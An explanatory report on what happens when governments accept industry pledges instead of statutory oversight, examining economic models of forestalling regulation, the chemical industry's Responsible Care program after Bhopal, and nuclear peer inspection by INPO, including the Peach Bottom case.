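# What happened when industries traded statutory oversight for self-regulatory pledges

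## What it means to accept a pledge in place of a law

Self-regulation means that an industry, or a single firm, sets its own rules and applies them to itself. Medieval guilds did this when they fixed quality standards for their members. Today self-regulation is used in advertising, stock trading, chemical safety and, since 2023, the development of artificial intelligence. The usual alternative is statutory oversight, meaning supervision by a public body with legal power to inspect, order and punish. Governments have often held back from statutory oversight, and occasionally given it up, because an industry promised to behave. Even when nobody signs anything, this is a bargain in which the firms undertake to do something and the state refrains from something it could have done.

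A pledge is a public promise about future conduct that no statute requires. In July 2023, for example, seven AI companies promised at the White House to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Self-regulation in its pure form involves no public body. One example is the American film industry's rating system, which keeps minors out of films with adult content. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI systems in use, describes the AI equivalent, in which companies set the standards and enforcement comes from reputation, contracts and pressure between firms. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a body that an industry runs or funds to write rules for its members and discipline them, sometimes with powers granted by law. FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, is an SRO.

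In co-regulation, industry writes or applies the rules, while a public body approves them and can enforce them. The European Union's Digital Services Act provides for codes of conduct of this kind. The think tank interface points out that these codes are formally voluntary but operate under a binding law and can have legal consequences in practice. A backstop is a public authority able and willing to act if self-regulation fails. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a backstop to the nuclear industry's own inspectors because it can shut down a reactor whatever they conclude.

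### Three different bargains

People use "self-regulation instead of law" to mean quite different things. Sometimes a state withdraws existing oversight and relies on the industry's word. This is rare, because somebody has to decide on the repeal and defend it, and anyone can compare the new arrangement with the record left by the old rules. The US Securities and Exchange Commission came close to this in 2004, when it let the largest investment banks calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

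Far more often the law is only a prospect, and the industry forestalls it by promising or doing just enough to stop it from passing. Between 2009 and 2011 mobile phone makers agreed with the European Commission to standardize the sockets on their chargers, and the Penguin Companion to European Union notes that the Commission obtained the deal by explicitly threatening legislation. Forestalling carries little political risk for a government, which seldom has to explain why it did not introduce a bill. It is also hard to evaluate, because the proper comparison is with a law that nobody wrote, and one can only guess how strict it would have been and how well it would have been enforced.

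In the remaining arrangement, the regulator stays and the industry adds its own rules beneath the regulator's. The state gives up little or nothing, so a good result is weak evidence that a pledge could have worked alone. Advocates of self-regulation sometimes cite such results as evidence that it could.

Real cases can be hard to classify. When the AI companies made their 2023 promises, they said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). On its face that describes a stopgap, but the promises could still end up forestalling a law, depending on what the legislature does next.

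### Why firms offer pledges and governments accept them

Firms have two main reasons to regulate themselves. The first is that they share a reputation. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, argues that outsiders usually cannot tell a clean factory from a dirty one, so an accident at one company damages the standing of all of them. Even a careful firm therefore needs its competitors to improve. The second reason is fear of legislation. An Australian government taskforce, whose findings appear in the Australian Treasury's *Approaches to promoting and coordinating industry self-regulation*, said that industries promote self-regulation when they have a reason to, such as raising consumer confidence or heading off government rules.

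*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* observes that firms sign environmental agreements with governments even where there is no strong regulatory threat, so fear of law does not explain all of them.

Pledges appeal to governments because firms know their own processes better than any ministry does, and because a pledge can be ready in weeks and needs neither an inspectorate nor a legislative majority. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting a goal and can cross borders where legal systems differ. However, *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical study of activists, firms and regulators, finds that the possibility of self-regulation reduces administrative costs but also causes delay.

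European institutions have tried to define when a pledge should not replace a law. The European Parliament's *Better law making* (2003) summarizes an agreement, since replaced, that ruled out both self-regulation and co-regulation where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), on audiovisual media, is less strict. It supports industry codes as a complement to legislation but not as a substitute for the legislature's duties, and it identifies a legislative backstop as an important reason why firms comply.

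### Free riding, adverse selection and moral hazard

A pledge made by a whole industry has weaknesses that a single firm's promise does not. One is free riding, in which a firm enjoys the shared benefit of the pledge without bearing the cost of keeping it. If nine chemical companies spend money on safety and the industry's reputation improves, a tenth that spent nothing gains as much as they do. Each of the nine can see this and so has a reason to stop spending.

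Adverse selection affects which firms join a program. Membership of a respected program makes a firm look responsible and may help in court as evidence that the firm took reasonable care. Firms with the worst records have the most to gain from this protection, so a program that doesn't screen applicants can fill up with the companies it was supposed to improve. Moral hazard arises after a firm joins. Membership protects the firm from some of the consequences of its own carelessness, so it takes less care.

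This would matter less if members could punish each other. Lenox gives the example of New England lobstermen, who cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes. Companies have no sanction that direct. Competition law forbids them to boycott a rival, fines among competitors worry antitrust authorities, and a member that dislikes a penalty can leave. Lenox's own research on Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's program, found signs of both adverse selection and moral hazard. But he does not think collapse is inevitable, because some firms would lose so much if the scheme failed and a law followed that they keep contributing even when others free-ride.

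### How much effort does a threat buy?

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled how firms might forestall a pollution law. The firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. The public sees this and decides whether to campaign for a law. If it campaigns, both sides lobby and the government sets a mandatory level of cleanup. Either way, the firms then produce and sell.

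Campaigning for a law takes a lot of time and money, because people have to learn what the pollution does to them, find others who care, and agree on what to ask for. The law is therefore worth less to the public once the time and money spent getting it are counted, and the firms can exploit that difference.

Suppose a law is worth 100 to the public, and a campaign certain to get it passed costs 40. Campaigning then nets the public 60, so the public is better off not campaigning only if firms voluntarily deliver something worth more than that. Firms therefore deliver slightly more than 60, and no law is passed. If the campaign costs 70, they only need to deliver slightly more than 30. If it costs more than 100, nobody campaigns and firms don't need to deliver anything.

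This implies that industries make more effort when the threat of a law is stronger. Two industries that do equal harm may make very different promises if only one of them faces well-organized opponents. In the 1998 draft of the paper, Maxwell and colleagues looked for this pattern in American data on 17 toxic chemicals from 1987 to 1992. States with more members of conservation groups per head had lower releases per dollar of industrial output. The researchers adjusted statistically for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. But membership is an indirect measure of the threat of a law, and states with many conservationists also differ from others in many other ways.

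A law may also fail to pass. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, add that possibility and reach a simple formula:

required effort = value of the law − (cost of the campaign ÷ chance that the law passes)

If the campaign costs 40 and the law has an even chance of passing, the firms need to deliver only 100 − 80 = 20. Up to this point, a weaker threat of legislation gets less from the firms.

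Firms do not always head off a campaign for a law, because they may prefer to risk the law. In this version of the model, their costs rise with the square of their effort, and the campaign costs only 10. If the law has a 15 percent chance of passing, an effort of about 33 stops the campaign, and the firms find that worthwhile. At 50 percent, they would need an effort of 80, which costs them more than risking the law, so they make no effort and fight the campaign. At 90 percent, they would need about 89, but they make the effort because the law is nearly certain otherwise.

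Firms can also end up doing more when they are unsure how much a campaign would cost their opponents. Suppose passage is certain but the campaign is equally likely to cost 30, 40 or 50. The cheapest course for the firms is then to deliver a little over 70, which deters even the best-organized opponent. Had they known the cost was 40, they would have delivered 60. Lyon and Maxwell offer this as one explanation of why American companies were promising to cut greenhouse gases in the early 2000s, when the federal government flatly opposed mandatory limits.

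In the model, forestalling a law can benefit the public as well as the firms. In the example with a campaign cost of 40, the public ends up with 61 instead of 60, the firms do 61 worth of cleaning up instead of 100, and nobody spends 40 on politics. Maxwell and colleagues show that both sides do better than they would have in a political fight when one side's lobbying has little influence on how well the other side's works. They warn that if campaigns become too cheap, firms might abandon voluntary effort and leave everyone worse off. They also concede that lobbying tends to produce weaker rules than society ought to have, and that voluntary effort may fall even further short.

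A larger difficulty is that the model treats voluntary effort as binding, as when a company builds cleaner equipment into its plant, but a pledge isn't binding. If an industry promises 61, campaigners stop pushing for a law, and the firms deliver 20, the public gets only 20 and has no law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* makes the same reservation in reviewing this literature. It says the gains depend on the initiative being genuine, and even then may be smaller than those from government regulation. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), whether society gains also depends on which policy instruments the regulator has available.

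The public may not weigh effort as carefully as the model requires. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. They asked people about strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described voluntary programs and asked again. The programs differed in depth (30 or 70 percent recycled content) and in breadth (half the companies or all of them), and breadth mattered more. Malhotra (2019) reports simulations in which the side favoring regulation won in 68 percent of cases when companies promised nothing, in 4 percent when all of them promised a lot, and in 16 percent when all of them promised a little. A shallow promise from every company thus gave the industry most of the protection that a serious one did. These results rest on responses to descriptions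 in a survey, and in a real campaign opponents could point out how shallow the promise was, but industries still have a clear incentive to make broad, shallow promises.

### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge may also break a law against deceiving people. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business conduct, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it. The FTC therefore has deception authority, the power to punish a firm for breaking its own public promise, which it can use when customers may rely on that promise. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the test is whether a material representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

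The law firm Kelley Drye's commentary *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* applied this reasoning to the White House pledges of July 2023. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, including two programs for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports that the agency warned businesses selling access to AI models to keep their promises to customers, whatever form those promises took.

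Vague wording makes a pledge harder to enforce. An investigator can check whether a company kept a promise to test every model before release, but almost any conduct is consistent with a promise to "prioritize" safety research. Kelley Drye acknowledges that the AI pledges leave this kind of latitude but notes that the FTC looks at the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, including implied claims, which limits the protection vague wording offers without eliminating it. The International Center for Law & Economics, commenting on the FTC's July 2026 proposal to treat undisclosed ideological steering of AI systems as deception, reviewed what the major AI providers had told the public and doubted that the agency would find a usable promise there. Under deception authority, a firm also takes on more legal risk as its pledge becomes more precise, while a firm that promises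 nothing avoids that risk entirely.

### Four questions for any pledge

Four questions let us compare cases as different as reactors and breakfast cereal: whether the pledge was specific, whether the industry kept it, who could punish a breach, and whether the outcome was better than it would have been without the pledge.

The hardest question is whether the pledge itself changed companies' behavior, and much of the literature does not address it. The OECD's *Industry Self Regulation* draws on 23 case studies, most of which had not been independently evaluated, and it leaves out areas where self-regulation had not worked. Comparing members of a scheme with non-members can also mislead, because the two groups may have differed before the scheme began (a selection effect).

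In February 1991 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. The goal was specific, and a public register of releases made progress visible. However, the baseline year was 1988, so cuts that companies had made before the program existed counted toward the target. Companies faced no penalty for missing the target or declining to take part. Maxwell and colleagues report that releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42 percent between 1991 and 1994, while releases of all the other chemicals on the register fell by 22 percent. On that comparison, the program accounts for at most the 20-point difference, and some of that may reflect companies' fear that mandatory limits on the 17 would come next.

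## Chemicals: Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster

On December 3, 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. It remains the deadliest industrial accident on record. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) puts the death toll between 3,000 and 10,000. The accident soon affected chemical companies with no connection to the plant. Insurers grew reluctant to cover any business that handled chemicals, and minor spills became front-page news. Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue."

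Opinion polls suggest that Anderson was right. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favorable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, while unfavorable opinion rose from 40 to 58 percent. Except for people living within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

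The industry responded with Responsible Care, a program of environmental and safety codes that Canadian chemical producers had devised in the mid-1980s. The US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, made it a condition of membership. King and Lenox date the American program to October 1989. Phillips, who managed it for the association, wrote in the magazine *Quality Digest* in 2006 that it was adopted in October 1988, but the association did not issue the first codes until late 1989.

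### What the state gave up and what members promised

The government repealed no regulations in exchange for Responsible Care. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, could still inspect plants and fine their owners. The Clean Air Act still applied, and factories had been reporting their toxic releases to a public register since 1987. In 1992 OSHA added a standard meant to prevent chemical accidents (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

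The industry hoped to avoid further regulation. A handful of sulfuric acid makers had founded the association in 1872 to protect members from harmful government rules. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study by Givel, who used previously confidential association documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Companies already knew what a law aimed at the whole industry could cost, because the government had charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up the country's toxic waste dumps when it could not establish who had filled them.

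If Responsible Care was meant to forestall regulation, it had limited success. By Phillips's figures, 87 percent of the program went beyond what the law required in 1988, but only 25 percent did by 2002. Legal requirements might have expanded faster without the program, but there is no way to observe that.

Members signed up to ten guiding principles and six codes of practice. The principles were broad; one was to make health, safety and the environment a priority in planning new products. Together, the codes listed more than 100 management practices, covering pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, the handling of products by suppliers and customers, and relations with the surrounding community.

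The codes set standards for procedures but not for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. This made it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a company had broken its promise.

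Enforcement was equally light. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. In one publication, the association told companies to "move at the pace that's right for them," as long as they reported continued progress. Nobody outside the company had to check the report, and the association had no equivalent of the nuclear industry's peer inspectors. Its stated policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none when King and Lenox wrote. It relied instead on embarrassment, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Executives from leading firms could press laggards at regular meetings.

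Activists at the Public Interest Research Group tested the program's promise of openness in 1992 by telephoning 192 participating plants with nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. According to Li and colleagues, 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the plants called. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

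### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the public register of toxic releases, which they matched to business directories listing the number of employees at each site. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large companies that owned roughly a third of the facilities.

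Pounds of waste are a poor measure of harm, because the register covers everything from chlorine gas to food coloring. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They based the weights on the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency action under federal rules, which is one pound for a highly toxic substance such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

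Members in 1990 tended to be larger than non-members, more concentrated in chemicals, and better known to the business students the researchers surveyed. Such companies have the most to lose from a bad industry reputation. They also tended to be dirtier, both because they worked in dirtier branches of the industry and because their plants emitted more than similar plants in the same branch.

That looks like adverse selection, but it has other possible explanations. The association imposed the program on its existing members, so the 1990 figures mostly show which companies had joined a trade association. Firms that joined over the next six years were also dirtier than non-members, but so were firms that left, and King and Lenox found no sign that polluters had rushed to join. They add that members may have reported their emissions more carefully.

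King and Lenox tested whether the program changed anything by measuring how much each firm's score improved each year between 1990 and 1996. Their two statistical models produced different results.

One model compared all members with all non-members, adjusting for size, sector, earlier emissions and the other measured traits. In this model, members improved more slowly than non-members, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. But this could be a selection effect. If members' plants were older, for instance, they might have improved slowly even without the program.

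The other model, a fixed-effects model, removes all lasting differences between firms by comparing each firm with itself at other times. In this model, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. However, the estimated effect is based only on the few firms that joined or left the program during those years. The estimate for firms was somewhat worse for the program than the simpler model's (−0.070 against −0.045 on the researchers' scale), but nearly three times as uncertain. King and Lenox concluded that they should be cautious about saying the program did harm, but could be more confident that it had not helped.

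King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the program began. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement in total toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, while members' rose by less than 2. The gap persisted in the fixed-effects version of the analysis, which makes it harder to dismiss, although the comparison included only three years before the program. They suggest the program may have improved non-members' behavior more than members' by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

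The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. A member company could therefore report large, real reductions even if Responsible Care had contributed nothing to them, and without the comparison group the program would have looked like a success.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger re-examined the question, handling the selection effect differently. They objected that King and Lenox's fixed-effects result depended on too few firms and that some of the data used to estimate plant size was unreliable. For example, a plant whose output fell by 20 percent might report the change to the register as 0.8, 8 or 80.

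Their method requires a factor that makes a company more likely to join but does not otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. In their example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow because it has to do some of the work anyway. Its Louisiana plant then enters the program too, for reasons unrelated to conditions there. Changes in pollution at such plants can therefore give a more reliable estimate of the effect of membership. For their full sample, which included companies with a single plant, the researchers used other predictors, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before the program existed.

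The final version of the study, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent compared with an equivalent plant outside the program. Pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year across the whole sample, so the increase offset about four years of progress. The estimated increase in pollution per unit of plant size was similar, at 15.1 percent.

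The method also has weak points. If Dow's engineers applied what they learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant, that plant would get cleaner for reasons unrelated to the program. But that error would make Responsible Care look more effective than it was, so it cannot explain the unfavorable result. Past membership of the association is a more doubtful predictor, since the companies that joined early may have had lasting traits that also made their pollution harder to cut. The size of the increase is therefore less certain than the absence of a benefit, on which both teams agree.

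### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favorable conclusion about safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms, again from 1988 to 2001, and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in the hospital, which employers must report to OSHA.

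Members' raw accident rate was higher, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members tended to run larger and more hazardous plants, so the relevant comparison is with how many accidents those plants would have had outside the program. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 percent. The estimated reduction was 86 percent for accidents involving leaks, fires, explosions or breaches of safety rules related to the program's codes. They found no statistically significant effect on fatal accidents alone.

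To correct for selection, the researchers used the share of a firm's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants. The Clean Air Act requires firms to cut these pollutants whether or not they belong to Responsible Care, so a firm with a large share of them can join, follow the program's pollution code at little extra cost, and benefit from the publicity. The equipment that controls these pollutants burns or absorbs fumes before they leave the plant, and the researchers argue that it does nothing to prevent a fall or an explosion.

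The size of the effect is open to doubt. The main result is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than researchers normally prefer. The estimates are also inconsistent. They imply that without the program, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year, but 6.70 of the narrower kind that the codes address. The second figure covers only some of the accidents in the first and so cannot be larger, which means at least one of them must be substantially wrong.

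A simpler method, which pairs member plants with non-members that resemble them on measured traits, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Member plants actually had 1.59 accidents per 100, so this would still mean the program prevented more than a quarter of the accidents they would otherwise have had. At $26 million in property damage per accident, the two estimates imply savings of $180 million to $800 million a year.

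Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that members may have benefited only in the program's early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. In their data, the share of hazardous air pollutants also did not predict which firms joined. This makes the correction for selection look less dependable, though it does not refute the earlier study, which covered different years and found a strong link.

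### Why safety might improve when pollution does not

If both 2013 findings are right, the same companies, following the same program under the same chief executives, became safer but not cleaner. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to who bears the cost. An accident damages the company's own plant, raises its insurance premiums and exposes it to lawsuits. Consistent with this, Barnett and King found that an accident that injured an average number of workers cost the company responsible about 1.4 percent of its market value within five days, and a death cost a further 2.6 percent. Many of the toxic releases on the register, by contrast, were legal, and cutting them did not necessarily save the company money.

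Cutting pollution also usually requires new equipment or a redesigned process, whereas safety can improve when senior managers pay attention to it and find and correct errors. Workers have good reason to cooperate on safety because they are the ones at risk.

But if accidents are so expensive, companies should have been preventing them already. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran answer that managers overlook things, and that the program worked by directing their attention to safety. Chief executives had to sign the annual report and face their peers, and plants had to audit themselves. This is plausible, but executives signed for pollution as well, so attention can explain the difference between safety and pollution only if it works just where acting on it is cheap and profitable.

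The law may also explain part of the result. OSHA's 1992 standard on chemical accidents applied to members and non-members alike, but it may have had more effect at the large, hazardous plants that members tended to own. The study adjusted for inspections, fines and plant size, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

The accident finding matters for policy because other industries have looked to Responsible Care as a model. The national commission on the 2010 BP oil spill recommended that offshore drillers set up a similar program. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, no empirical evidence at that point showed that Responsible Care or any similar program had reduced accidents. They see their result as support for self-regulation that complements government rules, since those rules help determine which improvements are profitable.

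### Repairing the industry's reputation

The program seems to have restored public confidence, as the industry intended. Barnett and King searched news reports from 1980 to 2000 and found 92 usable accidents in which somebody was hurt or killed, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For the five days after each accident, they compared the share prices of other companies with chemical operations to the prices predicted from the movement of the whole market.

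Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the drop was about 1.1 percent. Once the program was running, the drop was negligible. Barnett and King checked whether investors were forgetting Bhopal as the years passed, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain the change.

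The improvement came because accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry than before. This protected non-members as much as members, which gave companies an incentive to free ride, yet the large companies kept paying for the program. Barnett and King say they cannot fully explain why. Earlier research suggests one possible reason, which is that chemical companies buy from each other, so large ones can put pressure on their suppliers.

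Barnett and King think communication is the most likely cause. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and improved its emergency center, which connects rescue crews with experts on the chemicals involved. A city manager who toured an Exxon plant said the fears were gone but some skepticism remained. But Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated. If membership did reduce accidents, investors may also have had good reason to worry less.

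This result bears on the models of forestalling described earlier, because Responsible Care members seem to have reduced the pressure on their industry without cutting emissions any faster than non-members. King and Lenox attributed this danger to the kind of resource the companies were protecting. Fishermen who ruin a fishery lose their catch, but pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging its reputation, which a trade association can try to improve without reducing pollution.

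### Outside auditors

The association first tried to check on its members in 1996, when it introduced a voluntary review by industry peers. More than 60 percent of members took part, but the reviewers did not audit the companies or report breaches of regulations.

In 2002 the association's board decided to require third-party verification. Phillips gives several reasons, including that the law had caught up with the codes, that performance had leveled off in some areas, and that outsiders gave the program little recognition and were calling for independent oversight. Members argued hard about the change. Some feared it would turn an ethical commitment into paperwork, and others objected to the cost during a downturn. Barnett and King mention reports that new leaders of the program also began to discipline lax members.

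Certification became compulsory from 2005. Companies had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round and had to renew their certification every three years. They could choose between the association's own management standard and a version that added health, safety and security to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Auditors examined headquarters and a sample of plants. Members also had to report performance data, which the association published by company. The companies paid for the audits, which can make auditors lenient.

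In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) tested whether certification improved safety, using data from 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. They found no statistically significant difference between the change in members' accident records after 2005 and the change at plants outside the program. In the 2014 version of the study, they suggested that companies already had good reasons to follow the safety rules, so an auditor added nothing. The study could also have missed a moderate improvement, because serious accidents are rare. The 2014 version, which used a somewhat different sample, recorded only 23 at member plants in the six years after certification began.

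Emissions data do not have this problem, because every plant on the register reports them every year. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, which covers 821 plants over the same period, also found no discernible effect on average.

This second result fits poorly with the most popular explanation for Responsible Care's poor record, which is that the program lacked penalties. King and Lenox had offered that explanation and suggested that "informed outsiders" might be needed to impose penalties. The association then brought in outside auditors, and members' emissions fell no faster relative to other plants. One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, so a plant with thorough procedures could pass with modest targets of its own choosing. Outside checking made the promise more credible but no more demanding. Certification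 may also have come too late to matter, since by 2002 the law already covered three-quarters of the program's requirements.

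## Nuclear power: peer inspection backed by a regulator

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission on the accident said that the industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence." That December, prompted by this advice, the utilities that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects nuclear plants and grades them. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which quotes the advice, studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO is probably the example that defenders of self-regulation cite most often.

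The government gave up no oversight in return. The same presidential commission also wanted strict federal standards, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept its power to license plants, inspect them, fine their owners and shut them down. INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) says INPO does not replace the regulator. The NRC checks whether a plant complies with federal rules, while INPO judges it against standards that often go further.

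Training comes closest to an exception. The NRC accepts accreditation by a board within INPO's training academy as meeting its requirements for training plant staff. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) that the agency had "delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak" in this area. The NRC can still observe the board at work.

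### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

In 2011 a typical inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up and reviewing their findings. They watched operators deal with simulated emergencies and looked at how managers found and corrected mistakes. INPO pays its staff about as much as the industry does, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

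Every plant was due for such an inspection every two years. Since 2021 INPO has alternated full reviews by teams of roughly 18 to 25 people with smaller visits. The smaller teams can have as few as four people, depending on how well the plant is doing. Between visits, INPO staff monitor each plant's operating data.

INPO gives each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. According to the oil spill commission, about 40 percent of plants received a 1, between 40 and 50 percent a 2, and the remaining 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

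At an annual conference, INPO's president takes the utilities' chief executives into a private room and tells them the grade of every plant. An executive whose plant received a 4 has to explain why on the spot. At the dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants that received a 1, and one former nuclear executive compared that recognition to winning an Academy Award. The chairman of American Electric Power told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

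Grades and membership in INPO also affect a utility's insurance, and Responsible Care had nothing comparable. Plant owners insure against damage, decontamination costs and lost power production through the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL charges less for plants with good grades, and INPO now gives it copies of the inspection reports. A utility that left INPO would have to notify NEIL and show that it had arranged equivalent oversight. No utility has ever left, and the oil spill commission thought that NEIL's board would quickly discuss canceling the coverage of any that tried.

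If a utility still does not respond, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. INPO can also suspend the utility's membership. When inspectors find something the law requires a plant to report, INPO tells the managers to report it. If they fail to report a breach of federal rules, INPO commits to making sure the NRC is told.

### What happened at Peach Bottom

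The best-known test of these arrangements took place at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a letter detailing the history of the case. Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded it to the NRC (Austin 1988).

INPO's inspectors had found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive they were worried about supervision, standards and the plant's culture. A year later they gave the plant a rating of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low," and when management reacted defensively, INPO sent a special letter. In April 1986 Pate went to Philadelphia to raise a recent mistake with the reactor's control rods. Similar events at other plants should have prepared the operators for it.

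The NRC was worried too. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, and in November the NRC's chairman met the company's chief executive privately. INPO had inspected the plant again in October and found some improvement, so it raised the grade to a 4.

Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room crews more professional. The engineers saw operators sleeping on duty, told management without result, and then went to the NRC. The agency received the information on March 24, 1987, according to its *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). A week later it ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours. People the company later interviewed described video games and rubber band fights in the control room, and said everyone in it had once been asleep at the same time.

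The oil spill commission writes that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate's letter says it was the contract engineers who alerted the NRC. By then INPO had been pressing the company for more than two years. It had correctly identified the weak supervision but had not persuaded management to fix it, and five months before the shutdown it had raised the plant's grade. The insurance arrangement did not visibly help either. The company had told INPO in 1984 to send its inspection reports to NEIL, yet Pate's chronology mentions no action by NEIL before the shutdown.

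INPO had more influence afterward. The chief executive asked it to convene a panel of industry experts, but the company then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that any improvements were unlikely to last, because the company's approach to running its reactors had not changed. In September the plant received another 5. When INPO's team reported further problems in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, whether they realized the company had just reorganized.

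Pate wrote in January 1988 that the company had disciplined operators and plant managers but had apparently held nobody at headquarters responsible. INPO asked the company to show his letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. In the covering letter to the NRC, Austin accepted responsibility on behalf of senior management and reported that the company was looking for an outsider to run its nuclear operations. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

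The NRC also took action against individuals. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, recommended penalties for the operators as well as the company. The first reactor did not restart until May 1989 and the second until December, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost to the company at about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the NRC's largest.

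Other utilities concluded that INPO could end an executive's career. That may well have made its private warnings more effective elsewhere, but at Peach Bottom they had failed until the NRC shut down the reactors.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

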